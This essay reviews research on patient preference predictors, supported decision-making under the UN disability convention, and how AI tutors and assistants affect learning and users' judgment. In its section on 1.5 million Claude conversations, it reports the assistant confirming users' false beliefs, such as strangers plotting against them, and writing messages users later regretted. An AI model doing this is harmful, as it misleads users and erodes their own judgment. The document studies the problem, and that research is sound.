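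Other researchers have tested simpler systems. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke, Jox and colleagues, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used data a hospital would probably have, and a third added more about the person's preferences. The best model scored 70.6 percent, and all three did better than the participants' own partners. The comparison with partners is more informative than the raw score because both predicted the same people's answers.

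Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, built 50 artificial patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. They gave 28 of each patient's choices between two treatments to GPT-4 and asked it to predict 20 more. It was right 70.5 percent of the time. Given only five choices, it was right 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

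*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), a study in Singapore, reports the highest figure, 86.7 percent agreement between participants and their AI agents. The 15 participants each trained an agent to act as their proxy in five scenarios about resuscitation. But they had entered their preferences as part of each round, which makes the task much easier than predicting the choices of someone who left only old emails.

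None of these tests shows that a language model could pick out the patients with unusual wishes. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) studied "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. In behavioural experiments, the twins could reproduce the average effect while revealing little about which individuals differed from it. Those experiments were not about end-of-life care, but a personalized predictor with the same weakness would add little to a survey.

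People's wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. The tests compare predictions with what people say they would want in imagined illnesses, because nobody can ask S what she wants now.

### Is a correct prediction enough?

The philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin object that respecting a patient takes more than predicting her choice correctly. On a strong version of this view, a surrogate should rely only on reasons and evidence that the patient herself would have considered. Suppose a predictor gives weight to how often women with S's type of insurance refuse tube feeding. S would never have thought of her insurance as a reason to die, so even a correct prediction would not be based on anything she cared about.

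A model trained on S's writing partly avoids this problem. But Starke and Jox, who helped build the Swiss predictor, argue that a language model can't understand and apply a patient's reasons as someone who has shared her life can. Earp and colleagues reply that doctors don't demand this of families. If a man tells his daughter that he would refuse treatment in a long coma, doctors will take her word for it, even if she never understood his reasons.

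They add that a model could point to evidence, such as an old email in which a man wrote, after seeing a friend's father unable to speak, that he would never want to live like that. His family could read the email and weigh it against everything else they know. But a language model can also give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with how it reached its prediction, so the family should trust the email more than the model's explanation.

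These are good replies to anyone who would rather rely on relatives, but they don't make a prediction into a choice. When a patient chooses, she can ask questions, surprise everyone and change her mind, and her doctors have to listen. A predictor only gives other people evidence about her. When she can no longer choose, this difference is, for S, a reason to regret what she has lost, but hardly a reason to ignore the evidence. It is a much stronger objection to using a predictor when the patient could still have answered.

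Some patients also care how other people work out their wishes. S, for instance, might not have wanted a hospital to search her social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people decide in advance whether to have a predictor and what data it may use. They cite a survey in which only 21.8 percent of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

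Surrogates may not give up control so readily. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen. But a common view among the interviewees was that surrogates should determine how to make the decision, whatever the patient would have preferred. Interviewees also worried that predictors might be biased against minorities or help hospitals deny people expensive care.

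The bioethicists Ballantyne and Style suggest using the predictor earlier, to draft instructions that a person can correct while she is still able to. If S had read such a draft at 25, she could have crossed out whatever was wrong, and her husband and parents would have had her own answer. *Promoting advance planning* reports that, across 11 randomised trials, ordinary help with writing instructions raised the odds that people would write them about fourfold, and that talking over several sessions worked best.

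### Article 12 and decisions with support

Many people with dementia, an intellectual disability or a mental illness can make a decision if someone helps them. Courts in many countries have nevertheless taken away their right to decide and given it to a guardian. Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that they have the same legal capacity as everyone else. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and make binding decisions, such as signing a lease or refusing an operation. Governments that join the Convention must also provide the support people need to exercise this capacity.

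The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the Convention, interpreted this in *General comment No. 1* (2014). It distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity, meaning a person's skill at making decisions, and says that a lack of this skill cannot justify taking away legal capacity. It therefore calls on governments to replace substituted decision-making with supported decision-making. A supporter might put a contract into plain words, interpret a person's gestures or go with them to the bank, but the person makes the decision.

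Sometimes even significant efforts at support don't establish what a person wants. The Committee then requires others to follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of their own view of her best interests. This closely resembles substituted judgment, since both call for an informed guess. The main difference is that under the Committee's approach, people must first try to help her decide. They also can't dismiss what she expresses now just because she would fail a test of mental capacity.

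Suppose a woman always said she would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if she had advanced dementia. She now has both conditions, doesn't remember saying it, and seems to enjoy her days. Substituted judgment would usually follow her earlier statement, while the best interpretation of her will might give more weight to her present enjoyment. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, points out that the Committee gave little guidance on what the new standard contains, so two conscientious judges could decide her case differently.

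The Committee has kept to its position. In findings collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025), it told North Korea to abolish guardianship and every form of substituted decision-making. Some governments read Article 12 less strictly. Australia joined the Convention on the understanding that it allows others to decide for a person as a last resort, with safeguards.

### Spain's reform

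*Supported Decision‐Making Inventory* gives Spain's Law 8/2021 as an example of the shift towards support. Under this law, judges can no longer declare an adult legally incapable or place her under full guardianship. They can appoint a curator, who normally helps her decide, and they must review the arrangement regularly. A curator may decide for her only in exceptional cases, when considerable effort has failed to establish what she wants. The curator must then use substituted judgment, which means considering her life history, beliefs and values and trying to make the decision she would have made.

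Within a week, Spain's Supreme Court had to apply the law to a hard case. A man with a hoarding disorder had filled his flat with rubbish, his neighbours had complained, and he refused all help. His wishes were clear, so the fallback for people whose wishes nobody can establish didn't fit. The court still imposed a curator to arrange cleaning and medical care, partly because it thought his disorder kept him from seeing that he needed help. A soft paternalist might agree with the decision, but it is hard to describe as support for his own choice.

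### What evaluations have measured

Researchers have studied how people experience supported decision-making much more than what it achieves. Casey, Trayer and colleagues (2023), in *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults*, reviewed 81 papers on how people with intellectual disabilities make everyday decisions, which techniques their supporters use and what gets in the way. Kúld, Frielink and colleagues (2026), in *Advantages and disadvantages of self-determination support strategies*, asked 10 relatives and 13 professionals about supporting people with the most severe disabilities. The participants reported advantages such as mutual trust and learning from each other, but these are the opinions of supporters, who have reason to think well of the support they give.

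*Perspectives on the essential skills of healthcare decision making* looked for tests of whether supported healthcare decisions work for children with conditions such as autism or an intellectual disability, and found none. The one study that met its criteria evaluated an online tool for making decisions jointly with professionals. That study reported six professionals' views of the tool but not the adolescents' views.

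Some harder evidence comes from a French mental healthcare trial that Tinland and colleagues published in 2022. The 394 participants had serious mental illness and had recently been in hospital against their will. Half got help from a peer worker, someone who had lived with mental illness, to write down what they wanted in a future crisis. Over the next year, 27 percent of this group were forcibly admitted again, compared with 40 percent of the others. This result is valuable, but fewer forced admissions don't prove that the documents expressed what their writers really wanted.

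Predictors are easier to evaluate than decision support because researchers can compare a prediction with the person's answer. They have no such answer to compare with a supported decision, since the person may have formed her view during the conversation. Researchers could still test whether people who receive support make more of their own decisions, stand by them later, and decide the same way with a different supporter.

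### Whose decision is it?

Critics often say that support can hide undue influence, which is why a different supporter matters. Under guardianship, everyone knows who made the decision, and a court can ask the guardian to justify it. But when a brother "supports" his sister in selling her house, the records show only that she sold it.

Article 12 requires safeguards against undue influence, and the Committee lists fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation as signs of it. These signs might reveal bullying by a person's brother, but probably not the influence of a kind sister who always explains her own favourite option first.

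Supporters may not know that they are substituting their own choices for the person's. In the early 1990s, many families and teachers used facilitated communication, in which a helper steadied the hand of an autistic person who couldn't speak, to help them type. The messages were often fluent and moving. In a 1993 experiment in New York State, researchers showed pictures to twelve of these typists and their helpers, sometimes showing the two different pictures without telling the helper. When the pictures differed, none of the typists named their own picture, and some typed the name of the helper's. The helpers had been writing the messages without realizing it.

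That experiment suggests a way to check other kinds of support, including an AI assistant's. A second helper, who doesn't know what the person chose, can explain the same options to her in a different order. If her answer changes, the first decision may not have been hers. If it stays the same, the helpers aren't producing it, though she may still have picked up her view from someone else, as everyone does.

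### When there is still someone to ask

A hospital might have a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time about which treatment a patient would choose, and a patient who can't speak after a stroke but can point at pictures. The predictor takes a second, while a speech therapist might need an hour to find out what she wants. If the hospital relied on the predictor for a hundred such patients, about ten would get the wrong treatment, which any of them could have prevented by pointing. The other ninety would get what they wanted, but the hospital would still have decided for them without asking. A more accurate predictor would reduce the number of wrong treatments, but it wouldn't involve patients in the decision.

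Good predictors could make this more common. Supporting a decision takes staff time, and a hospital that already has a probable answer will find that time harder to justify. Hospitals could guard against this by withholding the prediction from staff until they have recorded what they did to communicate with the patient.

Doctors can also sometimes wait until a patient is able to decide. A patient with delirium may think clearly again in a few days, and doctors can often keep her alive until then. If she then refuses a treatment, they can stop it, whereas death is irreversible. Prediction becomes necessary when a decision can't wait, the patient can't take part even with help, and she left no instructions that settle it. All three conditions have held for S for months.

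The woman with the letters meets none of them, so her assistant should ask her about the rebate. It can still use predictions to decide which letter to mention first, or to notice that "throw it all away" doesn't sound like her and ask again.

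## What AI tutors and assistants do to their users' abilities and aims

Even if an assistant asks the woman what she wants and she says she wants to learn to read, it may still read her letters to her so quickly and clearly that she never practises. Researchers test for this by letting people work with an AI and then measuring what they can do without it.

### Answers or hints in a Turkish high school

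In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help on nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils worked on practice problems and took an exam without books or devices. Every exam problem resembled one of the practice problems.

Classes differed only in how they practised. Some used their books and notes, others used a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and a third group used a GPT-4 tutor. The tutor's hidden instructions included correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and a direction to give hints instead of answers.

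| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor that gives hints | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by about a sixth. The message pupils sent it most often was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems, it got only 51 percent right, but its errors of reasoning on a practice problem had no clear further effect on how pupils did on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues therefore think the main trouble was that pupils used it as a crutch.

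Pupils who had the tutor did more than twice as well in practice as pupils with books, but no better or worse on the exam half an hour later. The trial can't show whether the hints or the teachers' notes prevented harm, because the tutor had both.

Pupils misjudged what they had learned. Those who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. A company that relied on pupils' opinions would not have noticed that the plain chatbot lowered their marks.

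### Six ways to use the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test on 52 programmers. The programmers had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once, and were told to finish as fast as possible. None of them had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half could consult an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

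Programmers with the AI assistant scored an average of 4.15 points out of 27 lower than those without it, or roughly 50 percent against 65. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, gives the second figure as 67. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the task and had to fix them, which was probably good practice.

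The assistant didn't clearly save time either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone who had it finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people who had the assistant by how they used it.

| Habit | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
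| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts, and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

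The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent, and the twelve in the last three about 69 percent, slightly more than the group with no AI. So the AI users' lower average came entirely from people who let the assistant do the thinking. This doesn't show that the others' habits would have helped them. The groups are tiny, and someone who stops to ask how a piece of code works when told to hurry may be a keener or more able programmer to begin with.

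Still, the table gives some evidence against a simple rule that assistants should withhold answers. The two highest scorers got finished code from the assistant first, then worked out why it ran. The slowest group, which kept sending errors to the assistant, also learned least. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents that write whole programs, because their users no longer have to think about what to ask.

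### Three classroom trials that disagree

These two experiments lasted a few hours at most for each person. Longer trials in 2026 produced very different results.

The most favourable result for AI in schools comes from Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Google's AI model Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic and wrote starting questions, pupils worked through the topic in pairs with Gemini, and then the teacher led a discussion. Gemini mostly asked guiding questions, and only 2 percent of its messages gave a solution outright. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other classes, about as much as with the remedial lessons in Mumbai and Vadodara. Given the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from almost nothing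 to about 0.49 standard deviations.

Stronger pupils gained much more. If the pattern Google found holds evenly across starting levels, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. Google suspects that weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers held some pupils back, so a tutor that works through text may give the least help to someone like the woman with the letters.

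AI tutoring made much less difference in Tennessee. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools for two years. Pupils who were behind in maths already had a daily remedial session, and in randomly chosen grades they spent it on Khan Academy, a website with exercises at each pupil's level. Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints but no answers, was available throughout. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or about 0.14 for a pupil who took part for all of the second year.

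Earlier studies suggest that the same exercises without AI would have achieved about as much. Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in 17 percent of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word replies or clicks on a suggested prompt. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that a keen pupil could use the technology as a good tutor but that most pupils don't.

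Universities worry that AI undermines learning, because students given a generic chatbot or a centrally designed tool have done worse in several studies, including the Turkish one. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) tested whether students would do better with tools designed by their own instructors. They invited instructors in subjects such as statistics and data analysis to design whatever AI help they thought would suit their students. Some built coaches that answered questions with questions, and others built practice exams or role-plays with simulated clients. The researchers randomly assigned 55 classes to start either at once or a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. Attendance, homework and course ratings didn't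 clearly change.

### Why some classes learned more

Li and colleagues credit the instructors, who knew their students and could revise a tool when it went wrong. One instructor rewrote a chatbot's instructions several times because it kept giving away the answers to discussion questions. This explanation is plausible and fits the Turkish trial, where teachers helped write the instructions for the tutor that did no harm. But an instructor who spends weeks planning how an AI should explain a topic may also explain it better in class. Their trial can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the extra planning, or show which of the many designs worked.

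Tennessee's classrooms had teachers too, so having a teacher in the room is not enough. The bigger difference seems to be that pupils had to ask Khanmigo for help, whereas in Sierra Leone working with Gemini was the lesson, and classes averaged about 15 hours with it. Struggling pupils often can't say what they don't understand, so an empty chat box is a poor place to start. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start the conversation.

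Other studies support this explanation. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors planned and led whole lessons for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and students learned as much as others did from human tutors. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help for pupils who had just made a mistake. Pupils were more likely to get the next attempt right, but any lasting gain was small and uncertain.

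However, learners don't always do better when they have to struggle alone first. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes an experiment in which students who could consult an AI tutor throughout learned more than students who had to study on their own before they got access. The second group sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available, which seems to have interrupted their studying. The students who gained most from constant access knew less at the start or were better at managing their own work.

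What pupils would otherwise have been doing also matters. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so Gemini may have replaced some weak lessons. The comparison pupils in Tennessee had small groups and other maths software, which left less room for improvement. These explanations are guesses, because nobody has yet varied the conditions one at a time. However, there is strong evidence that pupils made little use of Khanmigo.

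All these trials measured progress towards a result a school had chosen. None tested whether a year with an AI tutor changed which subjects pupils cared about or what they hoped to become.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

The best evidence about how AI assistants affect people's values and decisions comes from records of ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in one week of December 2025. The paper calls a person disempowered in a situation if she has false beliefs about it, judges it by values that aren't really hers, or acts against her own values.

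Losing a skill doesn't count unless the user needs it for one of these things. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost little if she has GPS. But someone who can't read depends on others to know what her landlord has written.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. A small AI model removed conversations with no bearing on the question, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It looked for three things:

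- Claude confirming false or unfounded beliefs, as when it told users that strangers were plotting against them
- users handing over moral judgments, for instance by asking whether a partner was abusive and accepting the verdict
- users handing over personal actions, such as what to text someone they were dating and how many hours to wait first

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, confirming false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1 percent of those about software.

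In about 0.018 percent of conversations, users showed that harm had actually happened, because they had acted on Claude's words in a way that went against their own values. Some had sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude wrote, and regretted it at once. The phrase "it wasn't me" recurs in the summaries. The woman might feel the same about a letter that an assistant wrote to her estranged sister.

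The researchers found no confirmed case of someone adopting moral judgments that weren't her own. They rightly don't find this reassuring, because a person whose values had shifted that way might never notice, or return to the conversation to complain.

### Users liked the conversations that put them at risk

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users showed regret about something they had done, but above average when they had come to believe something false. People can often tell that a message didn't sound like them, but they don't recognize a belief as false while they still hold it.

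This matters because developers use people's ratings to build preference models, which score an assistant's answers during training. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's judgment and generated up to 32 answers to each. The answers that the preference model scored highest were about as likely to take over the person's judgment as answers chosen at random. Training on raw approval would probably give worse results, but this preference model offers users no protection.

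High ratings might also mean that people like to hand over some decisions, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. A tired man who asks for a polite way to cancel dinner may be using his evening as he wishes. The researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not distinguish him from someone who can no longer write to a friend without help. Doing so would require following people for months.

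The study has other weaknesses. Claude models rated conversations with Claude, and some of the researchers work for Anthropic. Over 95 percent of the models' ratings were within one level of human ratings, but the scale has four levels, so rating a "mild" case "moderate" would count as agreement. Among conversations that users had rated, problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That could reflect changes in Claude, in who leaves ratings, or in how much people tell it. The figures are better used as a rough guide to where problems occur, which is far more often in conversations about personal life than in technical work.

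### Recommenders and what people want to want

People can explain themselves to assistants, but recommender systems, which choose the next video or post on a social media feed, rely mostly on what people do. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that this reliance on behavior makes them bad at serving what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. For example, a smoker who lights a cigarette wants to smoke but may also wish not to have that desire.

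Brown gives a simplified formula for ranking posts that gives a predicted like a weight of 1, a comment 3, a share 10 and likely clickbait minus 10. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, or looked up because her husband was speaking. The formula treats all of these alike. In an experiment Brown cites, people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Though they weren't paid to, 78 percent kept limits on until the final weeks, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day.

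Second-order desires are easier for an AI to serve than end-state preferences, because a person already has them and can report them. The woman may want to be someone who reads in the evenings even though she reaches for the television, and an assistant can learn this without predicting her future. Brown therefore wants platforms to ask people what they would like to see and let them control it.

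But some second-order desires come from shame or from other people's expectations. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting shows and music with lesbian themes. Someone brought up to be ashamed of such feelings might have asked the same services to filter out those suggestions, and a system that obeyed would have kept them from learning something true about themselves. This seems a good reason to make filters easy to change, and to avoid treating what people want to want as final.

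Recommendations can also mislead people about themselves. In another of Brown's examples, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees many posts for conservative Muslim women, infers that she behaves like one, and starts to avoid her relatives. But the system chose the posts because of her neighbourhood. A short explanation beside each post would have prevented the mistake.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

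Both companies publish documents on how their assistants should behave. In its constitution for Claude, from January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to flatter people or try to make them use it more. It accepts that people will rely on Claude, and asks whether a person would, on reflection, endorse that reliance. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can just write it. This changes if she has said that she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for her.

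To apply this test, Claude has to guess what the woman would think about her reliance if she considered it carefully, which is a prediction of an end-state preference. But Anthropic uses the prediction to protect how she develops, not to hand her a result early, much as Khader uses a forecast as a reason to start a conversation. If Claude suspects that she would regret never having tried to read, it can say so and let her answer.

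The test has the same weakness as other appeals to later approval, since a woman who has had every letter read to her for five years may approve of the arrangement only because she is used to it. Anthropic also earns money when people rely on Claude, which is a reason for someone outside the company to check how Claude applies the test.

An October 2025 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec added a section that tells models to respect people's ties to the real world and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer has told an AI maths tutor to give hints without solving the problem, and a pupil orders it to ignore this and solve the problem anyway. Under the Spec, the tutor should keep guiding him, because a developer's instructions normally outrank a user's.

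The OpenAI rule is more predictable, since a school can set it and a pupil can know in advance what will happen. Businesses that build on Claude can set similar limits. But most people use chatbots without a teacher setting the rules, and for them the Spec mostly directs the model to do what the user asks. Anthropic's test covers those people, but it relies on the model's judgment about them.

Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations from a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so their study can't show whether the constitution helped.

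### Does she want to learn, or to have it done?

A user's first request rarely shows how they will go on to use the assistant. The two programmers who scored 86 percent on the Trio quiz began by asking for the code, as did those who scored 39 percent. Four others began by asking questions but within half an hour were handing the work over to the AI.

What people do next is more informative. *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026) describes one student who asked an AI for a complete program and kept adjusting it until it passed the automatic marker. Another first asked the AI to check a line of code. When the AI's example left him unsure about a general point, he asked about it, then wrote his own version with a different variable name. An assistant could reasonably keep explaining things to the second student.

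The first student may have wanted to learn but had three deadlines that night. *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (2026), a study of students who program by instructing an AI, found that the best performers tended to explore and ask about what they were building more than the weakest did. An assistant that treated students' habits as their wishes would therefore give explanations to those who needed them least. Brown's complaint about recommenders applies here too. The study also found that AI replies often combine an explanation, feedback and a full solution, so a student who wants only a hint often gets the answer with it.

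So the assistant should usually ask a short question about the task at hand, such as "Shall I read this one to you, or would you like to try first?" The woman might try reading the school's letter herself and have the eviction notice read aloud. Being asked every time would become a nuisance, so she could also set a rule for a few weeks and drop it whenever she liked.

A school can insist that a fourteen-year-old do his own algebra, and a hospital can insist that a trainee nurse learn to calculate doses without help, because patients will depend on that skill when the system is down. An adult with her own post has no such obligation.

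When the assistant guesses whether a user wants to learn or only wants the job done, one mistake is easier to notice than the other. If it teaches someone who only wanted the job done, she will be annoyed, and may complain or switch to another product. Someone who wanted to learn will probably thank the assistant for doing the job and, like the Turkish pupils, may not realise that she has learned less. A company that corrects its assistant according to complaints will therefore gradually train it to do the job for everyone. To notice the second mistake, the company would have to occasionally invite people who said they wanted to learn to try a task without help, and show them how they did.
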